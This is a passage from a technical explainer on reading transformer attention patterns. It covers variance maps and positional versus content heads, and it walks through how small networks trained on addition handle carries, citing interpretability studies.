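A difference between the average attention maps for correct and incorrect runs doesn't prove that attention caused the errors, because harder examples can change both attention and accuracy. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) measured the share of attention that ten language models gave to a false claim in a question. The share was higher on incorrectly answered questions in all ten models, and significantly so in nine. But a longer claim has more tokens to attend to, so the analysis also used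 a regression that included the claim's length. In arithmetic, the carry pattern is a similar confounder, so correct and incorrect runs are easiest to compare when they share it.

It also matters whether "correct" refers to one digit or to the whole answer. If each of six answer digits is independently right 95% of the time, only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of whole answers are right. A filter on whole answers would then discard 23% of the runs in which the digit under study was right. Errors also tend to cluster. In the multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues, the remaining errors concentrate in the two middle columns of the product, so a whole-answer filter would mainly remove runs with errors in those columns.

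When a row predicts one digit, an example should normally count as correct if the model gets that digit right. Kruthoff scores accuracy per token, and Quirke and Barez sort failed sums by which answer digits were wrong. Whole-answer correctness suits rows whose results affect several digits. If the model continues from its own output, a wrong digit changes the input to every later row, and when the answer is written in reverse order, it can also make the next carry wrong. Supplying the correct earlier digits at each step avoids this, but then the attention maps no longer describe the model running on its own.

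### Two heads with the same mean

Two heads can have the same mean attention map even if only one of them responds to the digits. For example, a head that looks for the carry into column i might put all its weight on the digits of column i−1, unless they add up to 9, in which case it moves all its weight to column i−2. The digits add up to 9 in one random sum out of ten, so the head's mean weights are 0.9 on column i−1 and 0.1 on column i−2. Another head could use those same weights in every sum.

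| | Jumping head | Constant head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight on columns i−1 and i−2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Variance of each weight | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0 |
| Weights when column i−1 adds up to 9 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Weights otherwise | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

A variance map, which shows the variance of each square across examples, distinguishes the heads. A few matrices from individual examples also distinguish them, because the jumping head never produces a weight of 0.9.

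Averaging the scores before the softmax would be worse, because the jump would almost disappear. If the jumping head gives a score of 10 to the column it attends to and 0 to the other, the mean scores are 9 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003.

Some studies summarise the spread in one number per head. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, introduced attention variability to distinguish heads that respond to content from heads that follow position. In the notation of *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022), it is

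$$V=\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i,j}\left|A_{ij}(x)-\bar A_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_x\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(x)}$$

where x runs over the inputs. In the jumping row, each of the two weights deviates from its mean by 0.18 on average, so V for that row is (0.18 + 0.18)/2 = 0.18. But if the other 17 rows of an 18-row matrix never vary, V for the whole head is only 0.01. A head can therefore have a low score and still do something important in one row, which is why the map is more informative than the number.

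Low variance can also result from diffuse attention. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* that variance depends partly on how concentrated the attention is, because a head that spreads small weights over many tokens has little room to vary. Their experiment still shows that a mean can adequately describe some heads. Halfway through training a language model with 124 million parameters, they replaced the attention weights of a quarter of its heads, chosen for low variance, with fixed patterns fitted to the heads' mean maps. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ended up only 0.77% higher. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled that increase. The rest of the network could adapt during the remaining training, so the test is more lenient than replacing heads in a finished model.

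### Splitting by carry pattern

High variance indicates that something about the input changes the attention, but not what. To find out, we can split the examples by a property that a candidate algorithm depends on, and compute one mean map per group. Kruthoff does this for three-digit sums below 1,000, using five groups:

- no column adds up to 10 or more
- only the tens do
- only the units do, and the tens add up to less than 9
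- both the units and the tens do
- the units do, and the tens add up to exactly 9, so the carry passes through them.

In a two-layer network, the resulting maps differ in the second layer, where one head's attention changes with the place the carry comes from.

For longer numbers, the number of possible patterns grows quickly, but each row needs only a few groups. For the row that predicts column i, it is enough to group examples first by whether column i−1 adds up to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10, and then to split the examples that add up to 9 by the same three ranges for column i−2. Among 1,000 random sums, the resulting five groups would contain about 450, 450, 45, 45 and 10 examples. Generating 200 examples for each group gives every map the same precision.

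The variance indicates whether a split is sufficient. For the jumping head, grouping by whether column i−1 adds up to 9 gives means of 1 and 0 for the weight on that column. The variance between the groups is

$$0.9\,(1-0.9)^2+0.1\,(0-0.9)^2=0.09$$

which is the head's entire variance, so nothing is left within the groups. If much variance remained, the head would also be responding to something else.

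Groups can also differ in ways other than the carry. Columns that add up to 10 or more contain larger digits on average, so a head that attends more to large digits would have different maps with and without a carry. Matched pairs reduce this problem. For example, 445+555 and 445+554 differ in one digit, but only 445+555 sends a carry out of the units column. Matching also mattered when Satariyan and colleagues replaced internal states of their multiplication network to change a carry. Inserting the average state of a group with a different carry produced the expected digit in about 10% of cases, while inserting states from individual examples with a matching column sum did so in 85–95%.

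When the correct attention target changes with every input, we can also compare each matrix with the attention predicted for that input. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), which studies two-layer transformers on random sequences, shows the first layer as an average but the second as individual matrices. It plots each individual matrix beside the ideal attention for that sequence and the absolute difference between the two. For addition, a researcher could compute this difference for every sum and average the differences instead of the attention weights.

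### Finding patterns in millions of matrices

Inspecting attention maps by eye is impractical in a model with thousands of heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) automate the initial inspection with AP-MAE, a masked autoencoder. It treats each matrix of 256 by 256 attention weights as an image and learns to reconstruct half of the image's patches from the other half. They trained it on 72 million matrices from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They put the weights on a logarithmic scale because a few very large weights otherwise prevented AP-MAE from learning the pattern.

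Katzy and colleagues trained AP-MAE only on attention matrices from correct predictions. They did not know whether incorrect predictions produce anomalous matrices, so they excluded those matrices as a precaution to help training converge. AP-MAE learned to reconstruct the main structures, and usually did only slightly worse on a StarCoder2 model it hadn't trained on. When the researchers grouped its internal representations of the matrices, they found recurring diagonals, vertical lines and square blocks. The square blocks did not appear when the input was random tokens, which suggests they depend on meaningful code.

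They then tested whether the patterns predict errors, this time with equal numbers of correct and incorrect runs. For each run, a classifier received only the pattern group of every head. It judged correctness with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result, just over 70%, was for predicting the end of a line with the largest model. Out of 2,000 predictions, switching off a few of the heads that most influenced the classifier corrected up to 271 more than it spoiled. Switching off too many made every correct prediction wrong. Switching off heads produced gains whether the classifier associated their patterns with correct answers or with errors, so the classifier doesn't identify which heads are harmful.

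AP-MAE can group matrices together even when their diagonals are in different places. This lets it tolerate shifting tokens in real code, but in arithmetic a diagonal one square further along can mean that the head reads a different column.

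## Finding why a query token attends to a key token

A large attention weight means that a key matched the query better than the other keys in its row, but it doesn't show which property of the tokens caused the match. Suppose a head attends from the equals sign in 54321+77779= to the first token. It could be responding to the digit 5, to the start of the sequence or to a distance of 11 tokens. To find out which, we can change the input and see whether the attention moves, or split the attention score into parts and see which part is large.

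### What the shapes suggest

A vertical stripe in an attention map means that many queries attend to the same key. That key's token may hold information useful to all of them, or it may be an attention sink, which receives large weights but passes on little information. A row with its weight spread over many squares means that one query collects information from many keys or matches none of them well. A diagonal can appear because each query attends a fixed number of tokens back, or because a stretch of text occurs twice and each token in the second copy attends to its counterpart in the first.

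Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, found several of these shapes in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, as it solved logic puzzles. In one head, each token attended mainly to itself, producing the main diagonal. In another, many later tokens attended to the newly derived statement "Gary is round", producing a vertical stripe. A third head had short diagonals where the model copied that statement into its list of known facts.

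One paper detects diagonals automatically by marking every attention weight above a threshold and computing the share of marked squares that have another marked square one row down and one column to the right. For a vertical stripe, the relevant neighbour is the square directly below (the paper's printed formulas for the vertical and horizontal scores appear to be swapped). The diagonal score doesn't distinguish a fixed offset from a copied span. It also misses the anti-diagonals of reversed answers, where the next square is down and to the left. An anti-diagonal rules out a fixed offset, because the distance between query and key grows by two tokens with each row.

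### Splitting a first-layer score into four terms

In the first layer of a network that adds position vectors to its embeddings, each token's vector is e + p, where e encodes the token and p its position. If W combines the head's query and key matrices, the score before scaling is

$$(e_q+p_q)^{T}W(e_k+p_k)=e_q^{T}We_k+e_q^{T}Wp_k+p_q^{T}We_k+p_q^{T}Wp_k$$

| Term | What makes it large | Possible example in 54321+77779=132100 |
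|---|---|---|
| Content–content | a certain token meets a certain token | an equals sign attends to a plus sign, wherever they are |
| Content–position | a certain token meets a certain place | an equals sign attends to position 0, whatever is there |
| Position–content | a certain place meets a certain token | row 12 attends to any 7 |
| Position–position | a certain place meets a certain place | row 12 attends to position 0 |

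Because the softmax ignores anything added equally to a whole row, a term matters only if it differs between keys.

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) plots the four terms for a language model and finds no strong correlation between words and absolute positions, so the two mixed terms contribute little there. Addition problems have a more rigid format than ordinary text. The equals sign in a five-digit sum is always at position 11, so its token embedding e and position embedding p always occur together, and a head can use either one.

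We can explain the attention in the rows that follow without looking at the weights. The query token in row 13 is an answer digit that could be anything from 0 to 9, and so could the operand digits it needs to attend to, so their values don't identify the column. If a first-layer head's attention pattern has the same diagonal bands for every sum, the position–position term must be responsible.

### Two heads with the same diagonal

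Two invented heads process the sequence 1 2 3 8 7 6, with positions 0 to 5. The position head gives a score of 4 to the key three places before the query and 0 to all others. The content head gives a score of 4 to any key whose digit and the query's digit add up to 9, and 0 to all others. If every digit and every position has its own coordinate in the token vectors, W has one block of entries for each of the four terms. The position head's 4s are in the position–position block, and the content head's are in the content–content block.

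The two heads have identical attention matrices. Both attend from 8 to 1, from 7 to 2 and from 6 to 3 because each pair sums to 9. The weights are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. In the first three rows, neither head has a match, and both spread their attention evenly.

Changing the sequence separates them. The table follows the row of the 7, with a dot for a padding token.

| Sequence | Position head attends to | Content head attends to |
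|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 8 7 6 | the 2, three back | the 2, three back |
| 2 1 3 8 7 6 | the 1, three back | the 2, four back |
| 1 2 3 · 8 7 6 | the 3, three back | the 2, four back |
| · 1 2 3 8 7 6 | the 2, three back | the 2, three back |

Padding has to go between the query and the key to be informative, because padding at the start shifts both and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Swapping tokens is often safer than padding, because padding lengthens the sequence. A network with learned position vectors may not have been trained on sequences that long, and its attention could change for that reason alone.

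Averaging attention maps over examples with random digits covers much of this test. The query's digit and the digit three places back sum to 9 in only one random sequence out of ten, so the content head's diagonal would disappear from a mean attention map. Averaging doesn't help with the plus and equals signs, because they are in the same places in every example.

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) turn the swap into a formal definition. They hold the query fixed and permute the keys. A head is positional on that input if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolic if each score moves with its key. They prove that the variance of the scores in a row is at most the average squared change in the score at each position plus the average squared change in the score of each key. A head can therefore be both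 positional and symbolic only if its scores are all equal, as in the first three rows above.

Real heads rarely attend purely by position or purely by content, so the researchers also measure how much a head does each. They swap two blocks of the sequence and compare the attention weights on those two places before and after the swap. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the row of the 7, the weights on positions 0 and 1 are (0.02, 0.93). After the digits 1 and 2 are swapped, the position head still has (0.02, 0.93). Its new weights have a similarity of 1 with the old weights, but only 0.04 with the old weights in reverse order. For the content head, these two similarities are reversed.

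They applied the scores to Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, using a list of 256 people and their favourite colours followed by a question about one of them. Heads in early layers were more positional and heads in late layers more symbolic. The balance also changed with the list position of the entry in question, so a head can be labelled positional or symbolic only for a given input.

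Permuting the keys separates the terms that contain e_k from those that contain p_k, but it doesn't show whether the query contributes its content or its position. To test that, we have to change the query token and keep the keys fixed.

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks with the same structure. In the first, each number in the sequence gives how many places back to go, so a 2 should attend two places back. The query's content selects the key's position. In the second, each pair of letters identifies the pair to go to next, so the head has to match content with content. Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on each task, then lengthened the input with symbols irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the network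 trained on the number task barely generalised. A similar drop in accuracy on longer inputs hints that a network relies on position, though networks can also fail to generalise for other reasons.

The same architecture can learn to attend by position or by content. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) analyses an attention layer that learns a positional solution from a small amount of data and a content-based one when the amount of data exceeds a threshold. We therefore can't predict the mechanism from the task alone.

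### Diagonals in large language models

Many large language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. The four-term split doesn't apply directly, but we can still ask whether the score varies with content or with distance.

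Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied diagonals in three open models, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The diagonals persisted when they replaced the text with random tokens. Before the rotation, the queries and keys of these heads pointed in almost the same direction for every token, which leaves a score of the form

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_{l}A_l\cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j)+\varphi_l\big)$$

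Here θ_l is the speed of the l-th rotation, and A_l and φ_l hardly vary between tokens. The score depends only on the distance i − j, and it peaks where the faster rotations line up. Some of these heads attended to the current token or one of the two before it, and others attended to tokens more than 500 positions back. A diagonal that appears while a large model adds two numbers may therefore have nothing to do with the addition, which can be tested by running the same head on random tokens.

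*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces other shapes to the same formula. If successive queries are similar and a slow rotation dominates, the scores barely change from one query to the next, and the map has vertical stripes. If the keys are similar too, it has diagonals. In one Qwen-2.5 head with a strong diagonal, the similarity was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys. When a head's queries change a lot from token to token, its attention jumps around the text irregularly, which is typical of heads that retrieve information by content. The paper also shows that a dominant rotation can produce several parallel diagonals, spaced by its period. The repeating position code of Ganesan's five-parameter adder has the same effect, so two bands may have a single cause.

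### A transformer small enough to trace completely

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a network in which every score can be inspected. It has one layer, one head, a context of eight tokens, and vectors with two components, so each vector is a point on a plane. The vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus sign, the network has to output the most recent even number. For example, in 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the answer after the final plus is 6.

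A head needs both content and position to solve this task, because the right even number may be anywhere and another may come before it, as when a 4 precedes the 6. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, there are only 96 possible input vectors, so Mahajne and Moldwin computed the score of every possible plus query with every possible key instead of relying on the attention matrices of particular sequences. Even numbers scored consistently higher than odd ones, and later positions scored higher than earlier ones. In the four-term split, the preference for even numbers has to come from the terms with e_k, and the preference for recent ones from the terms with p_k.

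The two preferences also have to be in proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an even key scores 20, any other key scores 0, and each position adds 2. From the final plus sign, the highest scores are

- 28 for the 6 at position 4
- 26 for the 4 at position 3
- 20 for the 4 at position 0
- 14 for the plus sign itself at position 7.

The 6 gets a weight of 0.88 and the 4 before it gets 0.12. If each position added 12, the plus sign would score 84 and the 6 would score 68, so the head would attend to the plus sign instead of an even number.

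The same plane shows the rest of the computation. In the upper half, the network predicts no particular number, while the lower half has a separate zone for each even number. The vector of a plus sign is already in the lower half. The head adds a value vector close to that of the 6, which moves the plus sign's vector into the zone for 6. For the first plus sign, adding the value vector of the 4 moves it into the zone for 4.

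This completely explains the attention in one trained network, from the embeddings to the output. Mahajne and Moldwin didn't repeat the analysis with other random seeds, and they note that two dimensions would not be enough for more complex rules.

### Why later layers are harder

In a second layer, the query and key also depend on the output of every first-layer head and of the first MLP. With three heads and one MLP, the query and key each have six parts (e, p, three head outputs and the MLP output), so the four terms become 36. Some of those parts mix information from other tokens.

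*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each hidden vector into a part that depends on position and a remainder that depends on context. Multiplying out the score as before then gives only four terms in any layer. These terms still show whether a head in a deep layer responds to position, but the context part combines the token itself with everything that earlier layers added. In an adder, it would contain both the digit at that position and a carry computed elsewhere.

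Tests that permute the keys have a related ambiguity. Permuting the input tokens changes the earlier heads' outputs. Permuting the vectors that enter the later layer also moves any position information stored in them, so a head that matches this information would count as symbolic even if the information is a column number.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

To look inside the context part, researchers need smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Many of these directions, called features, are active on a recognisable kind of text, such as names of countries. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, insert this sum on both sides of the score:

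$$\text{score}=\sum_{f,g}a_f\,a_g\,v_f^{T}Wv_g+\text{terms with the bias and the error}$$

Here f runs over the features of the query token and g over those of the key token, a is how strongly a feature is active, and v is its direction. The sum is exact, so its largest terms show which pairs of features contribute most to a score.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18+5=23, and it answered yes. When they replaced the 5 with a 6, it answered no. The difference appeared in two groups of heads that attend from the 23 to the second operand. A query feature for numbers 5 apart interacted with a key feature for the number 5. This raised the attention scores of one group, which attends when the two sides agree, and lowered those of the other, which attends when they don't. With the 6, the signs of these effects were reversed. They found no clear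 evidence that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23.

They used an intervention to test the same groups of heads on a question about whether bananas are yellow. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" one on the query side redirected the attention and changed the answer from yes to no. For the sum, they report only attention patterns and attributions, so their explanation of the sum has less support.

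The method explains a key's score, but the key's attention weight also depends on the other keys' scores. In the row of the 7 above, a score of 4 gave a weight of 0.93, but if another key had also scored 4, the weight would have been 0.49. Kamath and colleagues have attributions for all keys, including negative attributions, but must inspect them by hand to learn why a head did not attend to other keys. They also leave out the effect of position, which is a serious gap for addition because the digit a head should attend to depends on its place in the number.

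### Heads with several jobs

An explanation that fits one task can miss most of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention across many texts, together with feature attributions. Researchers already knew that one early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger, Kamath and colleagues found that the same head also attends from the second token of a year to the first, as in 1776, which the model splits into 1 and 776. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

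The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs, so they appear to be distinct mechanisms. But the attributions didn't show each mechanism's limits. They suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. However, when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

Another head shows that a key can contain information that earlier layers copied from other tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a query feature for Ivory Coast paired with a key feature for Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature there.

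Luger and colleagues suspected that the head connects places that don't belong together. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. In 98% of 185 test sentences that each listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. But with other African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median weight was only 0.27, and many of the head's ordinary examples didn't clearly fit the rule. The rule predicts the head's attention well on controlled inputs but explains only part of its behaviour on real text.

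### Splitting the query and key matrices

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights into parts, instead of dividing the vectors that enter a head into features. Each query and key matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in the residual stream. The decomposition is trained so that only a few subcomponents are necessary on any input, and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, and RoPE makes each pair's strength depend on the distance between the two tokens.

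Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In its second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. This pair makes tokens in several heads at once attend to the ones just before them. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had it, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

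The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation and line breaks. This pair is strongest at longer distances and draws attention back to earlier boundaries in the text. One head's attention map can therefore show both a diagonal and vertical stripes for separate reasons, and the decomposition measures how much each contributes to the score. Another pair connects verbs such as "is" with the word "it", sometimes with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

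The results suggest that a head is sometimes the wrong unit to explain, because one mechanism can span several heads and one head can take part in several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues analysed attention within one layer at a time and have not yet studied how subcomponents interact across attention layers.

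## Addition: diagonal bands and the carry

Diagonal bands show which columns a model attends to when adding, but not what it computes from the digits. For small models trained from scratch on addition, researchers have worked out much of this computation by ablation. They remove a component's output, or replace it with an average, and see what errors result. The carry has been the hardest part to explain, especially when it passes through several columns in a row.

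### Three heads, one column apart

Quirke and Barez call the pattern in their one-layer adder a double staircase. Each of the three heads has its own pair of bands, and the pairs are one token apart. In 54321+77779, the row that predicts the thousands digit (row 13) therefore receives digits from three columns:

| Head | Digits it attends to | Tokens back | Proposed subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 7 (tens) | 10 and 4 | whether the column produces a carry |
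| Second | 3 and 7 (hundreds) | 11 and 5 | whether the column produces a carry or adds up to 9 |
| Third | 4 and 7 (thousands) | 12 and 6 | the last digit of the column's sum |

The maps for 10-digit and 15-digit adders have staircases of the same width.

Only the third head's bands mark the digits to be added in that row. To explain the others, Quirke and Barez divide addition into three basic subtasks:

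- Base add gives the last digit of a column's sum without any incoming carry, so 4 and 7 give 1.
- Make carry checks whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- Make sum 9 checks whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case the column passes on any carry it receives. (The paper's definition once has 0 instead of 9, but its pseudocode has 9.)

Let C be 1 for a column that adds up to 10 or more, let N be 1 for a column that adds up to 9, and let both be 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm for an answer digit is then

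$$A_i=(D_i+D'_i+C_{i-1}+N_{i-1}\,C_{i-2})\bmod 10$$

In 54321 + 77779 = 132100, the base sum for the hundreds digit is 3 + 7, which is 0 modulo 10. The units add up to 10 and the tens to 9, so the carry from the units passes through the tens and makes the hundreds digit 1.

Ablation supports the third head's role. On sums without carries, replacing its output with an average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct digit. Without the third head, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the ten digits, which would produce a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

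This test is less informative about the first two heads because carry-free sums don't need a carry signal. On sums in general, removing the second head had a moderate effect and removing the first had little. We would expect this order because the second head's column produces a carry in 45% of random sums, while a carry from the first head's column propagates in only 4.5%.

The heads can't complete these subtasks alone. If a head's attention weights are the same for every sum, its output is one vector for the first digit plus one for the second. The outputs for 5+5 and 0+0 then add up to the same total as the outputs for 5+0 and 0+5. A correct carry signal would give different totals, because only 5+5 produces a carry. The heads can deliver the digits in a convenient form, but the MLP has to apply the threshold for carrying.

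Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP works like a lookup table. The first head has two possible results, the second three and the third ten, which makes 60 combinations, each with one correct answer digit. Half of the combinations would add 1 to the base sum. They argue that the MLP is large enough to store the table, but they did not test this experimentally. The attention map and the ablations are therefore much stronger evidence for which columns the network uses than for how it combines them.

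### Where three columns are too few

The formula uses only two lower columns, so it should fail when a carry starts below them. In 445+555, the carry into the thousands starts in the units, so the formula gives 0 instead of 1.

Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. Their network had low loss on sums such as 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one column of 9, but high loss on sums such as 445+555=1000. Extra examples of long carry chains in the training data had not prevented this. A second network had the same weakness, although it was trained with a different random seed and optimiser and its answers began with a plus sign.

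The trained network may not even apply the formula consistently. In their later study of larger adders, Quirke and colleagues give 555+446 as an example of the failure, where the one-layer network answers 0901 instead of 1001. The formula would give 0001. The network's hundreds digit is 9, so the carry from the units did not reach it, although only the tens column, whose digits sum to 9, lay in between.

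The formula gets an answer digit wrong if the two columns to its right both add up to 9 and a carry enters the right-hand one. We calculate that a network using the formula throughout would get 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. This is close to what Quirke and colleagues report for the one-layer adder, which is 99% accurate.

With three or four heads, the one-layer adders that Qiu and colleagues trained do better than the formula. On 10,000 random five-digit sums, their accuracy was 89.1% with one head, 98.7% with two, 99.9% with three and 100% with four. The formula would get 98.65% of whole answers right, or 99.8% of individual digits. Whether the published accuracy counts whole answers or digits, the networks with three and four heads must have handled some of the longer chains. This is hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that three adjacent digits per head are too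 few. Small weights on other columns may have contributed, even though the clearest bands cover only three.

Quirke and colleagues tried to improve the one-layer adder by adding more long carry chains to the training data and increasing the number of heads to four or five. They also replaced the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the network more rows between the question and the answer. None of these changes lowered the final loss. The extra rows could not have helped, because in a one-layer network no row can use the results computed in another. The smallest network that reduced the loss significantly had two layers with three heads each.

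### A second layer for the carry

A two-layer network can add the digits of each column first and deal with the carries afterwards. Kruthoff found this division in networks that add three-digit numbers with sums below 1000. These networks are encoders with no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. Three equals signs follow the operands, and the network outputs one answer digit at each of them. It outputs all three at once, so writing the answer in plain or reversed order makes no difference to the computation.

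In the first layer, the two digits of a column attend to each other. The head adds information about the other digit to the residual stream at each position, which still contains that position's own digit. When Kruthoff removed the own digit's contribution, average accuracy fell to 13%. After the first layer, the hidden states are grouped by whether the column's digits add up to 10 or more, and columns that add up to 9 form their own group.

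In the second layer, the equals signs collect these results. If only the tens produce a carry, for example, the equals sign for the hundreds digit also attends to the two tens digits. One of the two second-layer heads, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, always mattered more than the other. The table lists the accuracy for the hundreds and tens digits after ablating this head or the final MLP, averaged over six networks that all had perfect accuracy before the ablation.

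| Where carries arise | Digits that need a carry | Without the decision head (hundreds, tens) | Without the final MLP (hundreds, tens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | none | 52%, 31% | 90%, 95% |
| tens only | hundreds | 100%, 49% | 14%, 99% |
| units only | tens | 58%, 100% | 89%, 10% |
| units and tens | both | 100%, 100% | 14%, 1% |
| units, then through tens that add up to 9 | both | 100%, 100% | 12%, 0% |

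Without the decision head, the network still adds every carry it should, but it often adds one where none is needed. The wrong digits are all 1 too high. The head therefore mainly prevents unnecessary carries. The error rate varies greatly between the six networks.

Ablating the MLP has the opposite effect. The network still gets most digits right when no carry is needed, but when one is, the digit is usually 1 too low. In one network, Kruthoff switched off about 86 of the final MLP's 128 neurons, chosen because they were more active on sums with carries. The network then got every digit right except those that needed a carry, which were all 1 too low.

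By separating the decision to carry from the carrying itself, these results fill in a step that Quirke and Barez left untested. But the three-digit task doesn't include the kind of sum on which the one-layer adder failed. With answers below 1000, a carry can pass through only one column whose digits sum to 9, and 445+555, where it passes through two, is just outside the range. Kruthoff also analysed one network trained on four-digit sums, where a carry can pass through two such columns, and it reached perfect accuracy with the same division of work between layers.

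The attention maps differ between versions of the network. In one run with less training data, information about the next lower column arrived in the first layer instead of the second. In a version with a causal mask, the first operand's digits cannot attend to the second operand, so the network combines each pair at the second operand's digit. An answer row can then get a column's total from a single token and doesn't need one band per operand. An analyst who looked only for the double staircase in the answer rows could miss this algorithm.

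### Following a carry through a run of nines

Quirke and colleagues set out to fix carry-chain errors in networks that write the answer in the usual order, leftmost digit first. The latest version of their study covers 46 networks. They trained 16 on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. Almost all have two or three layers, and the numbers have 5 to 15 digits. The researchers made difficult cases, such as long carry chains, more common in 60% of the training examples.

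The repair worked, and 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. Of those 29, 27 can add. Networks of this kind solve sums such as 555555555+444444448=1000000003, where the carry starts in the units column and passes through eight columns whose digits sum to 9.

Their algorithm replaces the yes-or-no carry with three states. A column's state is 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if they sum to 9. In the units column, a sum of 9 gives state 0 because no carry can come in. To combine two neighbouring states, the algorithm uses the higher column's state unless it is U, in which case it uses the lower column's.

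This lets a network work from left to right, as the digits of the second operand arrive:

| Digit pair completed | 445+555: column, then running state | 445+554: column, then running state | 345+555: column, then running state |
|---|---|---|---|
| hundreds | U, U | U, U | 0, 0 |
| tens | U, U | U, U | U, 0 |
| units | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First answer digit | 1 (1000) | 0 (0999) | 0 (0900) |

In 345+555, the hundreds settle the first digit immediately, and the later columns cannot change it.

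The additional work is visible in the attention map. In the one-layer adder, nothing before the equals sign contributed to the answer. An earlier version of the study describes a two-layer adder for five-digit numbers. Its heads already compare digit pairs in rows 8, 9 and 10, where the last three digits of the second operand are the input. Ablating one head that attends to the units in row 10 affected the four highest answer digits but not the tens or the units. The tens digit also depends on the carry from the units, but it was unaffected because the network calculates that carry again in row 15, just before predicting the tens digit.

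The diagonal staircase remained in the answer rows, where attention heads still added the digits of each column. Quirke and colleagues had considered whether the network used a more compact algorithm that finished the whole calculation by the equals sign, but they rejected this idea because the network kept adding digits after that point.

To test whether the networks use this algorithm, Quirke and colleagues applied activation patching to four of them, replacing an internal state with the one from another sum. When the replacement altered just the carry that decided a chain, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. Replacements that left this carry the same had no such effect.

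The patching results also depart from the simple left-to-right table, although the three-state rule still describes the logic well. Each column's own carry acted as a yes-or-no signal, which the networks calculated as soon as both digits were available. But they resolved carry chains later than the algorithm requires. The final carry appeared when the network needed it for an answer digit, and it did not come from the position of the equals sign.

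Quirke and colleagues mapped the algorithm of one five-digit adder to 48 of its 152 components. When they replaced the other 104 with averages, the adder retained 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, it retained none. In a stricter test, they replaced the unmapped components with their states from different sums, and the adder retained 62%.

All the accurate adders perform the same subtasks in an order the algorithm allows, but the heads that perform them differ from network to network. Several heads can also supply the same information. In a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts, three heads deliver the borrow, subtraction's counterpart to the carry. Patching all three changed the answer digit every time, while patching any one alone had almost no effect. A head that seems irrelevant when researchers ablate it alone may therefore be part of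 a group the network depends on.

The evidence is strongest for the four networks with patching experiments. For the others, it comes from an automated search for components with the right attention pattern, position and response to ablation. Quirke and colleagues have not shown that any single head selects the digit pair that decides a chain.

### How the bands form during training

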